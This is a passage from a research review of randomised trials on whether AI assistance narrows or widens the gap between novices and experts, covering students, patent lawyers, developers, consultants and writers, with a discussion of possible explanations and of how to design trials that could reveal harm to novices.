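### Results for weaker and stronger students

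Three of the four trials compared effects by baseline skill. Liu and colleagues used their screening test to exclude people and to check that groups were similar, but their main analyses of the fraction experiments don't compare the AI's effect on weaker and stronger participants. Those experiments therefore support the claim that people learn less with AI, but no claim about the weakest participants in particular.

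The table gives effects, in percentage points, on tests taken without AI. For the Tennessee trial, it covers the first-exercise question only for pupils under the mastery rule.

| Trial | Baseline skill | Weaker half | Stronger half | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Last year's grades | −4.2 | −6.8 | No |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Last year's grades | −1.4 | +0.5 | No |
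| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Earlier maths test | +0.5 | +3.0 | No (p = 0.53) |

In Turkey, GPT Base raised practice scores by 17.8 points for the weaker half of students and 10.1 points for the stronger half, a statistically significant difference. A school that looked only at practice scores would have seen the gap narrow. In the exam, GPT Base appears to have lowered both halves' scores. The estimated loss was smaller for weaker students, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

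A rough estimate from the published regressions is that, without AI, the weaker half of students would have scored about 20% in the exam and the stronger half about 44%. GPT Base would then have reduced the weaker half's marks by 21% and the stronger half's by 15%. So weaker students lost fewer points but perhaps a larger share of their marks. Neither comparison is precise enough to show that one half was harmed more. The estimate for the weaker half alone also falls slightly short of statistical significance, so it is less certain that GPT Base harmed weaker students than that it harmed students on average.

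The Tennessee results are also inconclusive. The 95% interval for weaker pupils runs from about −5 to +6 points, and for stronger pupils from about −3 to +9. The tutor may have helped only stronger pupils, helped both groups a little, or done some harm to weaker ones. Many pupils also had no earlier test scores, and among those who did, the average gain was only 1.5 points. The reported gain was larger among pupils who gave three correct answers in a row, but this does not measure baseline skill, because they did so while using the platform.

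The two versions of the paper seem to differ on which students gained at Middlebury. In the March draft, Contractor and Reyes wrote that gains were concentrated among "middle-performing students". In July, they reported that gains tended to be larger for students with higher college grades and scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, than for those at the bottom.

The March and July results can both be true because they come from different comparisons. The March result compares the distribution of test scores in the two groups. The median score was well above the control group's in the AI group, while scores near the top and bottom differed less. But the student with the median score in the AI group may have started as a weak student whom the AI helped a great deal or as a strong one whom it held back, and only the July comparison sorts students by what they could do beforehand.

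The July result suggests amplification, and Contractor and Reyes warn that access to AI may widen gaps in learning. The result is tentative because each quarter of the 211 students had only about 53 people, roughly 26 with AI and 26 without. The estimated effect in each quarter is therefore uncertain by about 13 points either way, twice the average gain. The weakest students at a selective college are also probably stronger than most people their age, although almost all participants were novices in the topics they studied.

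None of these trials shows that AI causes weaker students to lose more than stronger ones. A school that wants to know whether its own tool does this would need a large trial, because even the 2,245 pupils with earlier test scores in Tennessee were too few to detect a difference of 2.5 points.

### AI that advises human tutors

Schools can also give the AI to the tutor instead of the student. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online lesson. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports a randomised trial of the tool in which 66% of students passed their lesson tests when their tutor had it, compared with 62% when their tutor did not.

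The "novices" here are tutors with low ratings or little experience. The pass rate rose by about 9 percentage points for students of the lowest-rated third of tutors, and by about 7 for students of the least experienced third. If each third by rating taught a similar number of students, the pass rate for students of the higher-rated tutors rose by about 1.5 points on average. The gap between tutors narrowed, with no sign in these figures that better tutors' students lost out. End-of-year exam results did not improve significantly, though two months of tutoring may have been too short to affect them.

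According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, human tutors with Tutor CoPilot asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away answers. GPT Tutor was instructed to behave in much the same way, but with Tutor CoPilot the human tutor decided what to pass on, so a student could not ask the AI for the solution.

Tutor CoPilot led to larger gains among students of low-rated tutors, but those students weren't necessarily struggling, so this doesn't show that it helps struggling students most. Struggling students may well benefit more than others if their school assigns them to its least experienced tutors, but they may gain very little if it assigns them to its best tutors.

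## Performance after the AI is taken away

Working adults need some skill of their own to notice when an AI assistant is wrong, even though they seldom sit exams and many will have the assistant for as long as they have the job. Students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse in exams without it, but trials with adults have found gains, losses and null results. Few of these trials included enough novices to establish how they fared.

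### Three months of patent drafting

The longest of the trials followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), an MIT economist and six Google employees, describe it in the working paper *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* A patent application explains an invention and sets out "claims", which define what the patent protects. Lawyers usually need years of practice under a senior colleague to write claims that hold up in court.

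According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the paper, the researchers approached 24 firms that regularly draft patents for Google, and 11 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers an AI tool and left 43 as a control group, balancing the groups by firm and experience. The tool, InFlow, was an unreleased Google product that could rewrite selected sentences, insert new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The AI group could use it in both their daily work and the trial's drafting tasks. The control group kept its usual legal software.

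"Novice" here means a lawyer with less than seven years in practice. The researchers took this cutoff for junior lawyers from an industry convention that Google's own lawyers recommended. Some of these juniors were therefore far from being beginners.

About 10 days into the trial, and again after about 90, the lawyers received notes and drawings for an imaginary invention and drafted part of a patent application. Access to AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 SD the first time and 0.38 SD the second. The second task was different and harder, and a change of 0.04 SD could easily be due to chance, so the slight increase isn't evidence that the lawyers had become better at using the tool. Juniors gained more than seniors on these drafts, so AI narrowed the gap between them while they had access to it.

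### Reviewing a draft without AI

At the end of the three months, everyone "redlined" a fictional patent draft without AI, marking corrections directly on the document. The researchers had used an AI to generate a draft full of errors of substance and style. Lawyers corrected its title, technical field, background, summary and claims, and wrote five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses.

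Some of the errors that reviewers look for in such drafts are single words. Patent lawyers use the term "patent profanity" for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection. If a draft says that a hinge must be steel, for example, a competitor might avoid the patent by making the hinge from aluminium.

Six attorneys from a separate firm graded the work, with two chosen at random to score each submission. They scored legal enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity" (wording the claims broadly enough to be useful) from 1 to 5. The graders did not know who had been given AI, so they could not favour the group they expected to do better. They might still have recognised an AI's style in the drafts, but not in the review, which everyone did without AI. The two graders' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59. This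 disagreement makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't favour either group.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (control / AI group) | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, day 10 | AI group | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Draft, day 90 | AI group | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Review, day 90 | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45 SD, juniors no average gain |

Seniors who had used AI for three months scored 0.45 SD higher in the review than seniors who had not. The trial found no average benefit or harm for juniors who had used it, but their scores were more spread out than those of other juniors. *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Rodchenko, describes more high scores and more low ones among these juniors.

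The average effect across all 91 lawyers would have hidden the difference between the groups. If the effect on juniors was about zero, the average was roughly +0.33 SD, almost the same as the gain on the first draft. A firm that saw only this figure would probably conclude that its trainees were learning from the tool.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, quotes Autor as calling AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". In this report's terms, Autor is describing levelling with the AI and amplification without it. The evidence is better for levelling than for amplification.

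### How much the juniors' result can show

According to Park, only 24 juniors completed the review, seven of them in the control group. In a simple comparison of groups this small, the estimated effect is uncertain by about 0.9 SD either way. The trial could easily have missed an improvement in juniors' judgement as large as the one the AI seems to have produced in seniors, or a decline of the same size. If one control junior had scored 2 SD lower, that group's average would have fallen by nearly 0.3 SD.

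The estimate of the seniors' gain is also imprecise. With 67 seniors, 22 of them without AI, the margin of error is about 0.5 SD around an effect of 0.45 SD. For the difference between the effects on seniors and juniors, the margin is about 1 SD. Statistical adjustments, such as for differences between firms, can narrow these margins somewhat, but they can't make up for a control group of seven. It is therefore uncertain whether seniors really learned more than juniors.

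The wider spread of juniors' scores would be a warning sign if it were real. An AI that affected every junior equally would shift their scores without spreading them out. If the average effect was zero and the spread grew, some juniors must have ended up worse and others better. But seven people are too few to measure a spread reliably. If scores follow a bell curve, the true SD among similar juniors without AI could be anything from about two thirds of the observed figure to just over twice as large. The split is a good reason to run a larger trial but weak evidence that the AI harmed anyone.

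Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since 42 of the 133 lawyers never completed the review. Dropout rates were similar in the AI group (31%) and the control group (33%), so there is no sign that the AI drove people away. But different kinds of lawyers may have left each group. If struggling juniors were more likely to quit the control group, the seven juniors who stayed in it would have been unusually good, and the AI's effect on juniors would look worse than it was.

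The lawyers also had a four-hour limit for the last draft and the review combined. If AI made the drafting quicker or less tiring, the AI group could have had more time and energy left for the review. This might explain part of the seniors' gain and might also have masked a loss among juniors.

The review also tested a different skill from the one the AI had been helping with. Autor and colleagues describe the review as close to the judgement work that seniors normally do without AI. The AI group never had to write a draft alone, so the trial can't show whether juniors became worse at drafting. Because an AI had generated the faulty document, people who had spent three months correcting AI text may have been quicker to recognise its typical mistakes. That would be a useful skill, but a narrower one than legal judgement.

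The original plan would have produced stronger evidence. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a trial of up to 350 lawyers with review tasks in both rounds, whereas Park lists a review only in the last round. An early review would have measured each lawyer's baseline reviewing skill, making the comparison more precise even with few juniors.

Google's involvement is another reason for caution. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study and paid its direct costs, and the participating firms depend on Google for some of their work. Google's lawyers also helped write the grading criteria. According to the registration, the researchers made the AI group twice as large as the control group partly because recruitment was difficult and partly to meet Google's goals for gaining users. An even split would have put more juniors in the control group, but with only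 24 juniors in total, it would have improved the estimate only slightly.

The independent graders reduce the risk of bias, and Google, which sells AI, has little reason to invent a disappointing result for juniors. The seniors' gain is more convenient for Google and needs independent replication. Three months is also too short to reveal effects on a whole career, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

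### Developers learning a new library

The patent lawyers, including the less experienced juniors, already had the skills they were using. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were learning something new and found clearer evidence of a loss. They ran the trial through a research programme at Anthropic.

The 52 participants were software developers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several operations at once, so they were novices in this subject. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) calls them "mostly junior", but AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that 55% had been coding for at least seven years.

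Each developer had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using written instructions and starter code. The researchers randomly gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a correct solution on request. The other half could use web search and documentation. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them to expect the quiz, but had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

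Developers who had used AI scored an average of 50% on the quiz, and the control group averaged 67%. (This is a gap of 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the control group's score, although Anthropic describes it as "17% lower".) The difference was 0.74 SD (p = 0.01). With only 26 people in each group, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the trial is much better evidence that there was a loss than of how large it was.

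In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it had saved.

The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Developers without AI ran into about three times as many errors while working, many of them on topics that later came up in the quiz, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Anthropic attributes the gap to the practice these developers got from fixing their errors. If so, an assistant that prevents errors also removes a chance to learn how to fix them.

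The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | Under 40% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | Under 40% |
| Relied on the AI to check code and fix errors | 4 | Under 40% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | At least 65% |
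| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | At least 65% |

The developers who asked only about concepts were faster on average than every other group except those who handed over all the coding. They learned about as much as people without AI, so learning did not require slow work. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. The highest score also comes from just two people. Anthropic does not claim that these habits caused the differences.

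*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its experiment with logic puzzles, people who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers removed it. The people who asked may already have been finding the puzzles harder, although the researchers tested everyone without AI beforehand.

### What the quiz measured

The quiz tested whether developers understood Trio, not whether they could build something with it on their own. It concentrated on debugging, reading code and concepts because Shen and Tamkin consider these the skills people need to supervise AI-written code. That focus is sensible for studying oversight, but a test in which developers wrote a new program without AI might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

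A more serious objection is that developers took the quiz straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may not predict long-term skill. Someone who delegates the first 35 minutes of work with a new library might study it properly the following week, or might keep delegating and never learn it. The trial can't show which will happen. The IT apprentices in Germany also answered questions immediately after working with ChatGPT, and showed no loss of understanding.

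*Opinionated Read*, a blog post about the paper, objects that the researchers don't describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. For instance, they don't name the coding platform, and features such as a built-in debugger could affect how much people learn. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people slower and less capable, as some readers have assumed. The trial doesn't show that AI made people slower, since the AI group finished slightly sooner.

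The assistant was also a chatbot, not a coding agent like Claude Code. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning because they leave the user with less to do. The trial also can't show whether the weakest programmers lost the most, because 52 people are too few to divide by baseline skill.

### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave Boston Consulting Group consultants the kind of work the firm would normally give to a data scientist. Most reported no coding experience, so although they were capable professionals, they were novices in the subject.

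A randomly chosen group had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had the same amount of training in using public resources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, in coding, statistics and prediction. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help at each stage but not complete them alone.

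Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. Those who already had some coding skill matched professional data scientists working without AI on the coding and statistics tasks, though not on prediction. This result, like experts' higher success rates in Claude Code, doesn't establish amplification.

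Afterwards, everyone answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better, but they did not find a loss of skill either. They compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that adds to a person's strength only while they have it on. Both groups had spent up to three hours on unfamiliar problems, and the consultants who used ChatGPT produced much better work but seem to have learned no more than those who struggled with a website.

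After the tasks, the ChatGPT group did worse than the control group on one measure, predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve. Its members were overconfident in ChatGPT, so practice with an AI doesn't automatically teach people when to distrust it.

The paper is unclear about how many consultants took part. It gives the sample as 986 in one place and 573 in another, and bases its performance results on the 487 who submitted work. If 986 started, about half submitted nothing. The comparison could then be misleading if, for example, weak consultants were more likely to submit work when they had ChatGPT.

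### Practice that improved unaided writing

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in learning experiments, AI often raises immediate performance while unaided ability stays flat or falls. There are important exceptions. In three large experiments, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (*Coach not crutch*, 2025) found that people's practice writing with AI improved their later writing without it.

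In the first experiment, 2,238 adults recruited online spent two minutes improving a badly written cover letter, which gave the researchers a measure of baseline skill. They then had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. The researchers randomly assigned them to practise on another letter with an AI tool, practise alone or skip the practice. The tool instantly rewrote a letter according to the five principles, and the user could edit the result. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

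People who had practised with AI scored 0.38 SD higher on this test than those who had practised alone. They had also put in less effort, typing about a quarter as many characters during practice. The next day, 87% of participants returned, and the AI group still had an advantage of 0.41 SD. By then, those who had practised alone did no better than those who had not practised.

In the second experiment, some participants received comments and a rewritten letter from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, while others looked up examples and tips on Google. The AI group later scored 0.20 SD higher than the editor group and 0.46 SD higher than the Google group.

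Lira and colleagues suspected that people were learning from the AI's examples, and the third experiment supports this. Participants who only read a letter that the AI had rewritten, without editing it or practising, improved as much as those who had practised with the tool. Unlike a finished letter, which shows how to write a good one, the answer to an equation doesn't show how to solve it. The researchers doubt that their result would carry over to maths or programming.

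The measured gains partly reflect how well the tool matched the test. The lesson taught five principles, the tool applied them, and another AI model, GPT-4o, graded the letters on the same five. Its grades agreed fairly well with human ones, but the benefit looked smaller when people judged the letters in a more natural way, by reading pairs of them and choosing which applicant they would rather interview. They preferred the letters of people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. By this measure, the AI group also did no better than people helped by professional editors.

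In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a trial of about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. He says students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after losing access to it. According to Midwest Frontier AI, a website that reviewed the study, the other students also used AI, but only for a final edit. The trial therefore mostly compared two ways of using AI, rather than AI with no AI.

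The cover-letter experiments are more informative about novices because they were so large. Lira and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on baseline writing skill. If the three groups in the first experiment were about equal in size, it would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 SD between the effects on weaker and stronger writers. If AI practice had harmed the weaker half on average, the stronger half would have had to gain more than 0.76 SD, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. A small group of very poor writers could still have fared differently, because a two-minute exercise is a crude way to identify weak writers and about three quarters of the participants had college degrees.

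## Why novices gain in some cases and lose in others

The trials had different results on who benefits from AI, partly because they measured different things. The table lists the main cases and, in the last column, who could catch a mistake before it affected the result.

| Case | Who gained | Who lost | What the researchers measured | Who checked the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan business owners | High performers, possibly | Low performers | Sales and profits | The owner |
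| Support agents, software company | Weak and new agents | The best agents, slightly, on quality | Problems solved per hour, customer satisfaction | The agent |
| Support agents, Alibaba | Low-rated agents | Top-rated agents | Customer ratings, returning customers | The agent |
| Office writers | Weak writers most | Nobody clearly | Grades and time with AI | Usually nobody |
| Argentine adults | Both groups, the less educated more | Nobody clearly | Score on one business problem with AI | The user |
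| Consultants, brand task | Nobody | Consultants on average | Correct recommendations with AI | The consultant |
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | Nobody | Experts (no novices took part) | Time per task with AI | The developer |
| German IT apprentices | Apprentices on average | Nobody clearly | Scores with AI | The apprentice |
| Turkish students, plain chatbot | Nobody | Students on average | Exam without AI | The student |
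| Turkish students, guarded tutor | Nobody clearly | Nobody clearly | Exam without AI | Teachers, who supplied solutions |
| Patent lawyers | Seniors, probably | Unclear for juniors | Review of a draft without AI | The lawyer |
| Developers learning Trio | Nobody clearly | Developers new to Trio, on average | Quiz without AI | The developer |
| Cover-letter writers | Weak and strong writers alike | Nobody clearly | Writing without AI | Researchers, who chose the principles |

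In most of these cases users checked the AI's advice themselves, and novices gained in some of them and lost in others. So leaving novices to check the advice is not enough to harm them. Only the Kenyan trial has good evidence that novices did worse while they had the AI than similar novices without it.

The table omits a widely cited paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. It reported that an AI tool greatly increased discoveries at a materials-science laboratory and the best scientists gained far more than the weakest. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. The paper would have been a prominent example of amplification, but its results can't support any explanation.

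### Supplying knowledge that novices lack

The simplest explanation for levelling is that AI gives novices knowledge that experts already have. This fits the results for support agents, office writers, Argentine adults and IT apprentices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the software company's assistant helped most with relatively rare problems, on which agents had less training and experience. This supports the explanation because even a veteran agent is nearly a novice on a problem that seldom comes up.

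The kind of task matters too. *AI and jobs* rates tasks on how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks and how much context they require. It treats a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of these measures. The review found that novices tended to gain more than experts on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones was mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, so the many trials in which novices gained more don't show that this result is equally common in ordinary work.

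Running a small business probably counts as complex, and the Kenyan assistant lacked much of the relevant context. But a lack of useful knowledge doesn't explain why low performers lost money. If the advice had merely been useless and they had ignored it, their incomes would have stayed about the same.

### Telling good suggestions from bad

Otis and colleagues think low performers lost money because they followed the wrong advice. Their appendix illustrates this with a diagram of suggestions whose effects on a business range from about −15% to +15%, with cutting prices among the harmful ones and renting out gaming accessories among the helpful ones. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers didn't measure the effect of each suggestion. They argue that users' judgement made less difference in earlier trials because the AI's suggestions on those tasks were nearly all helpful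 or nearly all harmful.

An invented example shows how judgement can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose 60% of an assistant's suggestions are good and add 10 points each to an expert's results, while 40% are bad and cost 20 points each. The expert accepts 80% of the good suggestions and 20% of the bad ones. A novice can't tell them apart and accepts 80% of both. If a good suggestion is also worth 10 points to the novice, the average effects per suggestion offered are:

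- Expert: (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = +3.2
- Novice: (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.8 × 20) = 4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6

But a good suggestion may be worth more to a novice, who is less likely to have thought of it already. If it is worth 16 points, the novice gains 1.28 points per suggestion despite judging the advice just as badly.

| Value of a good suggestion to the novice | Effect on novice | Effect on expert | Pattern |
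|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −1.60 | +3.20 | Crossover, novices harmed |
| +16 | +1.28 | +3.20 | Amplification |
| +24 | +5.12 | +3.20 | Levelling |

With these numbers, the novice loses when a good suggestion is worth less than about 13.3 points, gains less than the expert when it is worth between 13.3 and 20, and gains more than the expert when it is worth over 20. A novice with poor judgement can therefore show any of the three patterns, depending on how much good advice helps them.

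The quality of the advice also matters. If 90% of suggestions were good and each good one was worth 10 points to both users, the expert would gain 6.8 points per suggestion and the novice 5.6. The difference would shrink from 4.8 points to 1.2. A better model could therefore protect novices without improving their judgement, as long as its remaining mistakes didn't become more harmful.

In the Alibaba trial, the lowest-rated agents showed poor judgement, accepting suggestions that didn't fit the customer's problem almost as often as ones that did, yet their ratings rose. A wrong diagnosis in a chat may do little harm, because the customer can correct it in the next message. A shop owner who wrongly cuts prices may not discover the mistake for weeks.

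Novices may find mistakes harder to spot when an AI agent does most of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company try to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Each had 30 minutes and a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Novices here are people who reported having little data science experience.

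The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without guidance, the agent invented a measure of leaving from facts such as working patterns, then used the same facts to predict it. The resulting model looked about 90% accurate but didn't predict who had actually left. Of the 15 people who submitted a trained model, 11 had this kind of flaw in their work. Two experts noticed the circularity in their own model, but no novice did. The novices' work was still more complete on average than the experts'.

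Ma and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their study can't show that the agent made anyone's work worse. The study also had only eight experts, three of whom scored zero on understanding what they had built. One had handed the work to several AI agents and run out of time to review it, so expertise couldn't help that person catch mistakes.

### Checking advice before novices see it

If novices can't tell good advice from bad, an expert could check it for them. Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort that learners need to make that judgement. They argue that AI widens gaps when learners judge the material themselves and narrows them when an expert checks it first.

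One study examined a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides with quizzes, but only for the macroeconomics half of the course. The lecturer made these with Google's NotebookLM from the course's slides and readings. A teaching assistant the students knew checked every item and corrected or regenerated anything vague or out of line with the course. Making and checking the materials took about two and a half hours over five weeks. The previous year's students had no such materials in either half.

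Each year had 85 students, who sat one exam with 50 marks for each half.

| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |

The estimated effect of access is the difference between the two changes, 0.73 − (−1.61) = 2.34 marks. About two thirds of it comes from the fall in microeconomics marks. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that macroeconomics marks would have fallen just as much without the AI materials. Data from a single earlier year can't test that assumption.

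The effect was concentrated among low marks. The number of students scoring below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class mark, fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics and rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. Relative to microeconomics, the share of low macroeconomics marks fell by 24.7 percentage points. This result persisted, at 20.7 points, when the researchers removed the five students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in the earlier year, but the average effect fell to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant.

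The researchers had no measure of baseline skill, so "novice" here can only mean someone with a low mark in the final exam. The study shows fewer low marks than expected, but not that students who started out weak gained most. Students may also have spent more of their revision time on macroeconomics because it had new materials, which would raise the macroeconomics marks and lower the other set.

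The study can't show that checking the materials made the difference, either. Nobody received unchecked materials, so the benefit could have come from having more podcasts and quizzes. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge this and suggest randomly assigning students to checked or unchecked versions of the same material.

Other evidence for checking in advance has a similar weakness. The guarded tutor in Turkey used solutions supplied by teachers and avoided most of the harm, but it also withheld answers. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, human tutors decided which suggestions to pass on to students, but no group of students received the suggestions directly. According to Columbia Business School, Holtz says there is some evidence that human coaches can help business owners use AI advice better.

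### Skill at using AI

In their trial of students who taught themselves about language models, Anand and Idan tested whether skill at using AI matters separately from subject knowledge. Students who had studied with ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, and those who had used other resources averaged 48%. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the exam.

Skill at using AI predicted who would gain more from ChatGPT (p < 0.05), but college grades (p = 0.59) and scores on the earlier subject exam (p = 0.2) did not clearly do so. Novices in the subject gained most if they were good at using AI, and much less if they weren't. This is amplification by skill with AI, with no clear levelling or amplification by subject knowledge.

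The trial is weaker evidence of harm. The paper's abstract says that people with little skill at using AI had "limited or even negative" returns, but its results section gives no figure for a loss. Also, 20 people dropped out of the control group and 9 dropped out of the ChatGPT group, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers measured skill at using AI. It first lists this skill among the things students rated for themselves, then says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked for a rating. The choice of subject also makes the two kinds of skill harder to separate, because people who are good at using language models probably already know something about how they work. Separating them would be easier in a trial about, say, accounting.

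The researchers also tested two kinds of help for novices using ChatGPT. Those who received an outline of the main topics, in a sensible order, averaged 45% in the exam, compared with 38% for those who didn't. Their scores were also less spread out, and the outline seemed to help people with little skill at using AI the most. The evidence for both benefits was weak (p between 0.05 and 0.10). Asking novices to study for four hours a day instead of three made no difference. They averaged 37%.

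The German apprentices who rated their AI literacy highly also gained more, which supports the idea that skill with AI matters. In Kenya, however, owners who often used ChatGPT before the trial did no better or worse than the rest. Frequent use is a poor measure of skill, but this result suggests that familiarity with a chatbot doesn't make up for poor business judgement.

### Replacing practice

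Good advice can also do harm if it replaces practice. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* with a simulated AI that was always right, so bad advice can't explain their results.

In one experiment, 132 American graduates had to work out the order of six objects from a set of clues. They solved puzzles alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. Novices were those who placed fewer objects correctly per minute than the median participant in the first round. One group could ask the AI to reveal the position of one object in each puzzle, and another group could ask for three. Each request reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point.

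The table shows the number of objects people placed correctly per minute in the final round, when nobody had AI.

| Earlier condition | Weaker half | Stronger half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.36 | 4.82 | 1.46 |
| AI that revealed three objects | 2.63 | 5.19 | 2.56 |

This looks like a crossover that harms novices. Weaker participants asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for stronger participants, and spent less of their time thinking alone. Afterwards, the weaker participants were slightly more confident than the stronger ones that they had found a strategy.

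The evidence for the wider gap is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest. They report that the gap was statistically significant with AI (p < 0.01) but not quite significant without it (p = 0.06). That doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, and each half of a group had only about 21 people. There is clearer evidence of harm from the AI that revealed one object. Weaker participants who had used it did significantly worse in the final round than those who had never had AI. It had also barely helped them during practice, so it may have distracted them.

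Lost practice could also explain why the learners in Turkey and the developers learning Trio did worse without AI after using it to get answers or code. This explanation doesn't imply that AI harms every learner, since the cover-letter writers could learn from the AI's examples.

It is less clear that lost practice harms novices more than experts. Novices have more to learn and may ask for help sooner, but the Turkish trial found no clear difference between weaker and stronger students. Lost practice also probably doesn't explain the losses in Kenya, where owners had the assistant throughout the two months and nobody expected them to perform without it.

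### Disrupting experts' routines

A tool that hinders experts can narrow the gap between them and novices without helping anyone. This may have happened at Alibaba, where the assistant seems to have divided top agents' attention between customers. Ni and colleagues cite earlier research in which multitasking in online customer service lengthened delays and left more problems unsolved. They also cite evidence that people who return to an interrupted case may have to work out the details again.

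Low-rated agents could have suffered the same disruption and still benefited overall, because they gained more from help at the start of a chat. But most of the lower-rated groups spent less time away from each customer when they had the assistant, so disruption could explain part of the pattern at Alibaba.

Checking an AI's work also takes time that experts could spend doing the task themselves. This probably contributed to the slowdown among the experienced open-source developers, who rejected most of the AI's suggestions. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the seven people who best understood their work completed an average of only 30% of what the task required, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Several experts had explored the data and questioned the agent's choices instead of letting it finish. With a longer deadline they might have produced the better work, so a short trial can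 make careful experts look worse than they are.

None of this explains harm to novices, who have fewer established routines to disrupt. It also doesn't mean AI must slow experts down. If divided attention caused the fall in ratings at Alibaba, top agents who handled one customer at a time should lose little or nothing from using the assistant, but the trial didn't test this.

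## Designing a trial that can reveal harm to novices

Many explanations for why novices gain or lose remain unresolved because researchers designed their trials to measure an average effect. They could not test anything else because they had too few novices or no early measure of skill. Researchers looking for harm to novices have to plan the trial around novices from the start.

Two works from 2026 offer advice on designing trials of AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts methods from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines, though nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised interview study by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports what 16 researchers learned from running such trials. Ten had worked on only one trial, and many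 of the trials concerned biological risks, so the interviews provide less evidence about ordinary workplaces.

### 1. Define the novices and the comparison

A company worried about recruits who don't know its products will learn little from a trial with experienced staff who are new to chatbots. The guidelines therefore call for describing participants by both their subject expertise and their skill with AI.

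Researchers also have to decide what people without the AI may use. Some trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed allowed only basic internet search, while others provided human experts. As with the German apprentices, a control group that can't look anything up or ask a colleague will make the AI look more helpful, or less harmful, than it would be at work.

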